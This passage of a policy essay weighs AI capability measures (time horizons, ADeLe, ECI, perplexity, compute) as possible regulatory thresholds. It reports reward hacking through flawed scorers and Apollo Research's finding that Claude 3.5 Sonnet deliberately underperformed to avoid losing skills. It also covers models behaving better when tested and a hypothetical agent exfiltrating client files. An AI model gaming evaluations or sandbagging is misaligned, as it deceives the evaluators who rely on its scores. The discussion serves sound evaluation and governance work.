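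Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and limited resources. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar rate on both halves, so messiness seemed to affect how well models did more than how fast they improved. Both findings come from models released before mid-2025.

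In METR's general reply to its critics in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors stood by the core results but agreed that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. The horizon describes how much human labour an AI system can replace, but it is often misread as the time the system can work alone. The system usually works much faster than a human.

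In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that used much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, including the design of new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports Witkin's view that the older tasks made the models look more capable than they were, but not his claim that the chart reveals almost nothing.

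### Benchmarks and paid work

Employers want programmers to write code that passes tests and that colleagues can use. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real software projects. It passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions that METR's reviewers checked was ready to use. The reviewers found problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality.

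Two other studies from 2025 tested AI on paid work and got very different results. OpenAI's GDPval took tasks from 44 occupations and asked experienced professionals to compare the models' work with a human's, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work as good as the human's or better in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 complete freelance projects, such as architectural plans and animated videos. The best AI agent produced work that a client would accept for 2.5% of the projects. GDPval gave models clearly described tasks with the necessary files, whereas the freelance projects were longer and involved many types of file. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, but the contrast shows how much a result can depend on how a study defines a task.

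OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Over the same period, success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing software that runs finished models, so a single average would be little help to a manager deciding which of those jobs to hand over.

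In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such data to calculate the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, which was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from ECI scores were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam concludes that the benchmark-based charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

The gap is real, but those ratios overstate it. The longer estimates are extrapolated from ECI scores and are not METR measurements. OpenAI and METR may also be estimating how long tasks take different groups of people. When Kwa and colleagues tested tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates are for its experienced staff and METR's are for outsiders, that difference alone would reduce the factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. Either way, the models are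 probably much less reliable on an insider's ordinary work than their time horizons would lead an employer to expect.

### Do intelligence tests predict practical skill?

Time horizons at least use tasks that resemble real jobs. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that abstract tests of intelligence, such as ARC-AGI, fail to predict performance on practical tasks. They compared models' ARC-AGI scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily have higher ratings. Scores for programming, answering questions and picking out names from text did not follow a common pattern either.

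These disagreements show that abstract tests predict imperfectly, not that they are worthless. Votes on LMArena partly reflect taste, so a clever model with a dull style could lose there. By contrast, scores on Hernández-Orallo's abstract C-test ONE agreed fairly well with the ECI for the few models he could compare.

Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This definition has the same form as Legg and Hutter's formula, with a distribution of practical tasks in place of the complexity weights. Dhar and colleagues therefore object more to the choice of tasks and to the idea of a hidden quality called intelligence than to averaging over a wide range of tasks.

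Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average score is not enough. Suppose one system solves all easy tasks, half of the medium ones and no hard ones, while another solves half of the tasks at each level. Both average 50%, but the first would count as more general under their definition because its successes are less scattered across levels of difficulty. An employer might well prefer the first system because it is easier to know when to trust it. Someone worried about dangerous skills should be more concerned about the second, which sometimes succeeds at the hardest tasks.

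### Predicting success task by task

You can't tell from GPT-5's time horizon which of the two-hour tasks the model will always fail. ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") is designed to predict this. Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published the method in 2025 in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a task can demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and the ability to model other minds. A few scales cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual the task is and how long it takes. A language model grades each task on every scale, from 0 upwards. They then look at how a system's success rate falls as each demand rises. The system's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, so each system gets a profile of abilities instead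 of a single score.

Suppose one task demands level 4 in mathematics and level 1 in chemistry, and another demands the reverse. A single index might rate them as equally hard, but a system with ability 4.5 in mathematics and 2 in chemistry will probably succeed at the first and fail at the second.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. A program given only a question's demand levels predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would answer it correctly. That accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. The method also predicted success on unfamiliar tasks better than programs given the text of the questions, which is stronger evidence that the scales measure something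 real.

ADeLe partly solves the problem of averaging, because its profile still shows a high level in one dangerous field. It does less to measure messy work, because its questions came from existing benchmarks and most have a definite answer. It also cannot predict how a system will handle a demand it has no scale for.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

No score for ability, general or specific, measures what a system tends to do. Suppose two AI accountants keep perfect books, but one of them also copies its clients' files to a private server. If the rewards depend only on the books, both get the same score.

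In some environments, an agent can earn the maximum reward by tampering with how that reward is calculated, and Legg and Hutter's measure counts this as success. METR has the same problem in practice, since an agent may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Uncorrected, such passes could make a dishonest agent appear more capable than an honest one. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and people then review them and correct the scores.

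A model's dispositions can also lower its score. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems, along with a document saying that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The model could still multiply as well as before, so an evaluator who saw only the lower score would have underestimated its ability.

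Evaluators therefore need separate tests of disposition, in which they give a system an opportunity to misbehave and observe whether it does. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness is closer to such a test than a measure of ability is, because it measures how strongly a system pursues a particular goal. But evaluators can only test for goals they have thought of, and a system that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

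### The case for leaving things out

Defenders of general measures can reply that these measures leave out particular skills on purpose. Legg and Hutter intended Deep Blue to get a low score because it could only play chess. A measure that gave a large weight to hacking would mostly test hacking, and its designers would have to change it whenever people thought of a new danger. A general measure could also give some warning of dangers that nobody has thought to test for, since a system that does well on unfamiliar tasks will probably be able to do some harmful ones.

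This is a good reason to leave out chess, chemistry or the usual names of password files. It does not apply to cost, reliability, vague goals or cooperation between copies, because these affect how much a system can achieve with any skill, including the general ability that Legg and Hutter set out to measure.

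## Could a formal measure set a threshold for general capability?

A measure can ignore cost, reliability and teamwork and still make a usable threshold, because a threshold only has to put each system on one side of a line or the other. To do that well, its indicator has to meet four conditions:

- An outsider can compute it, or at least check it. Otherwise the developer decides whether the rule applies.
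- The result comes early enough to act on. A model can cause harm inside a company before release, so a score that arrives at launch may be too late.
- Near the cut-off, it puts systems in the same order as the hazard does. Mistakes among very weak or very strong systems don't matter, because those systems stay on the same side of the line.
- It still works when developers have a reason to manipulate it.

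*Training Compute Thresholds* judges compute by similar criteria, but adds that the indicator should rise with a developer's spending, so that the rule does not burden small companies. This criterion concerns fairness rather than accuracy, and a law can address it separately, as California does with its revenue threshold.

### Order without distance

None of the four conditions requires a scale with equal steps, which is fortunate because nobody knows how to construct one for general capability. METR's time horizons illustrate the problem. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5. In hours, that increase was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was only slightly more than one doubling, compared with more than six doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Both counts use the same measurements, and no independent measure of ability exists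 to show which spacing is right.

The other scales have the same weakness. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits an S-shaped curve to benchmark results, but a somewhat different curve could fit them about as well and would space the models differently. Log-perplexity has a natural unit, the bit, but halving a model's prediction error does not make it twice as capable.

A capability cut-off doesn't need a scale with equal steps, because stretching or squeezing the scale keeps the systems in the same order and moves the cut-off with them. For example, a rule for every model with a longer time horizon than GPT-5 covers the same models whether METR counts in hours or in doublings. OpenAI's idea of successive limits doesn't need equal steps either, since developers could choose each limit based on what they learned at the previous one. Rules about the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's threshold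 for dramatic acceleration, do need equal steps.

However, the cut-off has to stay at the same place in the order, which is difficult if test scores drift. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example from tests of behaviour rather than ability. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so their test scores were too low. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing them.

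If capability tests drift in a similar way, a cut-off of 70 points will mean something different each year. A cut-off of "at least as capable as this older model" keeps its meaning as long as evaluators give both models the same test. The older model must stay fixed, because a cut-off tied to the current leader would rise whenever a better model was released.

### Six measures against four conditions

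| Measure | Can outsiders compute it? | Does it come early? | Does it follow hazard near the cut-off? | Does it survive manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No, it is uncomputable | No, it needs a finished agent | Poorly, as hard tasks hardly count | Unclear, but companies could lobby over the reference machine |
| Sampled tests (AIQ, C-test ONE) | Yes, with access to the model | No, only after most training | Unclear; C-test ONE agrees with the ECI, but on only ten models | Partly; new questions prevent memorising but not deliberate failure |
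| Learning efficiency | Chollet's formula no, ARC yes | No, only after most training | Poorly, as it can miss existing skills | Poorly; practice lowers the formula's score, and ARC scores depend on the set-up |
| Log-perplexity | Partly; it needs the base model and a secret common text | Yes, during pretraining | Partly, as it misses later training | Poorly, as a developer can easily make it look worse |
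| ECI | Yes, for released models | No, only after most training | Partly, as it misses specialists | Partly; faking many benchmarks is harder than faking one |
| Training compute | Partly, from chips and cloud records | Yes, before training | Less each year, as methods improve | Partly; less compute usually means less ability, but distillation weakens the link |

No measure meets all four conditions. Universal intelligence fails the first, and a regulator that used a sampled test instead would have to defend the choice of reference machine.

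Of these measures, only compute and log-perplexity give a warning before a model is finished, but changes in training methods are making them less reliable guides to what the finished model can do. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations, and o3 is more capable than GPT-4.5 despite predicting text less well. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by thezvi, thinks perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better training method lowers a model's perplexity but doesn't show up in a count of operations.

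Compute is easier for outsiders to check than log-perplexity. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing how the customer's model works. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham had to base their analysis of log-perplexity on 13 scores that OpenAI chose to publish, measured on code that OpenAI keeps private.

The ECI probably tracks hazard best among general-purpose models because it scores them after all their training, but this means the score isn't available until training ends. An evaluator could test a partly trained model instead. However, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum on how its members test for dangerous abilities, cautions that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning.

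### Forty models, five of them hazardous

An imperfect ranking matters more or less depending on what the rule does to systems above the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 models take a general test scored from 0 to 100, and five of them could help someone cause serious harm.

| Score | Harmless models | Hazardous models |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 2 | 2 |
| 70–79 | 3 | 1 |
| 60–69 | 5 | 1 |
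| 50–59 | 7 | 0 |
| Below 50 | 18 | 1 |

A regulator is choosing between a cut-off at 70 and one at 50. One hazardous model scores 62, and another, a specialised biology model, scores 20.

| | Cut-off at 70 | Cut-off at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 8 | 21 |
| Hazardous models caught | 3 | 4 |
| Hazardous models missed | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 |

The lower cut-off catches one more hazardous model but raises 12 more false alarms. If the rule halts development, those false alarms stop 12 more harmless projects. If it only requires two weeks of closer testing, they add 24 weeks of testing, which many people would accept to find a dangerous model. Squaring the scores and both cut-offs would change none of these counts, so the regulator can make this choice with a purely ordinal scale.

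Neither cut-off catches the biology model. A cut-off at 20 would, but it might cover nearly all the harmless models as well.

### Screening instead of deciding

Now suppose that every model with a score of 50 or more is tested closely for dangerous abilities. The test flags every hazardous model, but also one harmless model in ten. Of the 21 models tested, the regulator restricts the four hazardous ones and about two harmless ones. If the general score alone had triggered the restrictions, the regulator would have restricted all 17 harmless models.

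Testing all 40 models would also catch the biology model, but would take almost twice as many tests. The regulator could instead add a second rule that any model trained mainly on biological data gets the close test, whatever its score. It would then find all five hazardous models with 22 tests.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers already work roughly this way. They first compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks, which takes days, and may also measure its perplexity on scientific text. If the new model is clearly weaker than one they have judged safe, they can stop testing.

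Otherwise they look for abilities that experts believe a novice lacks and would need to cause serious harm, such as skill at laboratory work. Testing for these abilities takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The most expensive method simulates much of an attack. For example, novices attempt a safe version of the steps for making a pathogen, some with the model's help and some without. Some developers also exempt models below a set amount of training compute, unless the models are specialised, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

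The Forum reports that developers may deliberately test more models than necessary, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test. Developers also have reason to be more careful near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could be an important step towards a dangerous ability.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends treating compute the same way, using it to select models for scrutiny and some precautions but not to make high-stakes decisions directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* would also let a compute cut-off trigger safeguards, provided that developers may remove them if later tests show they are unnecessary. This makes a low cut-off more acceptable, because a false alarm then causes a delay rather than a permanent restriction.

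A compute cut-off can be too high to be a useful filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) observed that no known model had crossed 10²⁶ training operations, so the proposed rules with that cut-off covered no existing model on the basis of compute. By the time such rules took effect, developers were already building some frontier models with less compute than that.

### When developers aim at the score

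Any capability threshold is subject to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated about monetary policy in the 1970s. In the example of the 40 models, the general score is a useful guide to the hazard because greater ability tends to raise both. A developer can break this link by changing the score without changing the ability.

Most worries about benchmarks concern scores that are too high. A company can train a model on the test questions, or on very similar ones, and get a higher score than the model's ability justifies. An inflated score misleads customers and researchers, but under a capability threshold it only causes a false alarm, and the company takes on duties it could have avoided.

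Scores that are too low are more dangerous. If the developer of the hazardous model with 62 points got it to score 49, even the lower cut-off would miss two hazardous models instead of one. Failing a test is also easier than passing it, because any system that can answer a question correctly can also answer it wrongly.

A low score may have an innocent cause, such as a badly designed set-up or a model that refuses to discuss the subject. The developer may also have caused it deliberately, or the model may be deliberately underperforming without being told to, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on Apollo Research's multiplication problems. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that an unexpectedly low score can be a reason to test more thoroughly.

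Training compute is a useful check here because a model cannot lower it by answering badly. If a model was trained with as much compute as the best models but scores like a small one, the evaluator should find out why. A regulator could also hold each company to the best result it has published, since companies want to advertise high scores.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer near the limit would want its model to look weak but its monitoring methods to look strong, because successful monitoring would let the developer exceed the limit. Auditors would therefore have to look for hidden ability in the model and exaggerated results in the monitoring.

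### More dimensions, more discretion

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticizes the ten-ability definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, arguing that any threshold based on a single number invites manipulation. Reynolds expects that if a law set the threshold at 85%, companies would train on material close to the tests, use long contexts and search tools to hide a lack of memory, and aim for 85% in every ability rather than excellence in the most important ones.

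Reynolds would weight the abilities partly by how closely each is associated with general intelligence in humans. In an example set of weights, reasoning counts for 14% and speed for 6%. A separate stability score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when conditions change, for example when evaluators remove its tools
- how much newly taught material it remembers after one, three and seven days
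- how far its errors fall over repeated attempts with feedback

The stability score is the geometric mean of the three parts, so one weak part lowers it sharply. To stop companies from training on the tests, evaluators would announce the types of test in advance but choose the specific tests by lottery. Afterwards they would publish the random seeds so that others could check that the draw was fair.

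Duties would depend on both scores. In the lowest of three illustrative tiers, a system with an ability score above 60% and a stability score above 0.75 would need quarterly assessments. The middle tier would require independent safety audits for systems that reach 75% and 0.85 and also meet a minimum for memory.

The lottery is a good idea for any measure. It prevents a company from preparing for specific questions. It also makes selective failure harder to hide, because a system that pretends to lack an ability has to do so consistently across many versions of a task.

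The tiers are less convincing, because they depend on companies wanting high scores. A system enters a tier only if it meets every threshold, so a company can avoid the duties if its system fails just one. With Reynolds's example weights, GPT-5's ability score rises from 57% to 64%, enough for the lowest tier. But GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories, and if it remembers nothing of what evaluators teach it, its stability score is close to zero. It would then fall outside every tier despite its full marks in mathematics. A criminal may need only one session with such a system to cause harm, even if Reynolds is right that it lacks general intelligence.

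A regulator could instead impose duties on any system that passes the cut-off on at least one dimension. That would close this gap but cause more false alarms. Someone has to choose between these rules and set a weight and a cut-off for each new dimension.

In one of Reynolds's examples, a hypothetical model scores 68% with equal weights and between 71% and 76% with the proposed weights, depending on how much the evaluator relies on human test data rather than theory about which abilities support others. The threshold for the middle tier is 75%, so if the model is stable enough, the evaluator's choice determines whether it needs an audit. Reynolds wants evaluators to publish the whole range, which would make the choice visible, but the regulator would still have to decide which score to use.

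Adding dimensions to the measure protects against developers who train for the test, but gives officials and lobbyists more to argue about. Those arguments matter much more when the result can stop a company from releasing a model than when it is used for screening, where a regulator can test any model that looks strong on at least one dimension.

### One scale or many

A deeper objection is that there is no single ranking of intelligence on which to set a threshold. Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate this with desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would work very badly in a forest, where obstacles force detours and landmarks are a better guide.

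Realists, who believe in a single capacity called intelligence, can reply that ants and people both solve the problem of finding a good route under uncertainty, and that one can compare how well they solve it. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the observer's description. They think there is no answer to whether the ant is more intelligent than a bird that remembers thousands of food stores.

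Oldenburg and colleagues connect the two views with different kinds of law. Realists tend to favour rules based on a system's general capability, whatever its use, along with licences and international standards. Pluralists prefer separate rules for each use, such as medicine or policing, and more public participation in writing them. The EU AI Act only partly fits the pluralist approach. Oldenburg and colleagues cite it as an example because it sorts risks by context, but its rules for general-purpose models depend on high-impact capabilities, not on any particular use.

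A threshold requires that, among the systems developers are building now, those with higher general scores are usually more hazardous. This can be true even if the realists are wrong, and a pluralist can accept it as a fact about language models trained in similar ways on similar data. Ho and colleagues found that a single number per model explained most of the variation in benchmark scores, and they did not have to assume that the number represents a real capacity.

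The two views differ more over new kinds of system. If realists are right, a low general score is reassuring about every hazard, even for a system with an unfamiliar design. Pluralism implies that the pattern could fail in any new kind of system, and the protein model ESM3 suggests that it sometimes does. Exempting a dangerous system is usually a worse mistake than testing a harmless one, so a rule should follow the pluralists and never exempt a system on a low score alone. It can still follow the realists in treating a high score as a reason to look for dangers that nobody has yet found.

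Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralists also have a problem. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and other properties, such as danger to others, become more useful for analysis. A regulator loses little from this, because danger is the reason for having a threshold.

### Who sets the cut-off, and on what evidence

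A formal measure cannot by itself determine where the threshold should be. The Frontier Model Forum says its report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability is concerning enough to require more safeguards, and that the answer depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. Reynolds leaves regulators to set the thresholds once they have results from many models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

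Developers know their models best, but they have the wrong incentives to set the threshold alone. A false alarm costs them money, while much of the harm from a missed hazard falls on other people, so even an honest company will tend to set the threshold too high. A public authority is better placed to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, using the results of tests that independent evaluators have run.

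If companies set a limit by agreement, as OpenAI proposes, they should do so before anyone knows whose model will reach it first. Once they know, the leading company would have a reason to argue for a higher limit, and its rivals for a lower one.

The evidence should be a record of each past model's general score and its results on tests for specific hazards. The authority could use this record to count the misses and false alarms at every possible cut-off, as in the example of the 40 models. It could then set the cut-off some distance below the score of the lowest-scoring general-purpose model that proved hazardous, to allow for better prompting, new tools and deliberate underperformance.

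Such a record will contain little data at first. In the invented example, the lower cut-off catches four of the five hazardous models. If those five were a random sample of all hazardous models, the 95% confidence interval for the share the cut-off would catch in future would run from about 28% to over 99%. Real models also do not form a random sample, because a few companies build most of them with similar methods.

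The authority should therefore start with a low cut-off and mild consequences, and adjust both as results come in. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives reasons to move a compute cut-off in either direction. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. If results show that models above the cut-off pose little risk, or if the rule begins to burden many small developers, the authority should consider raising it.
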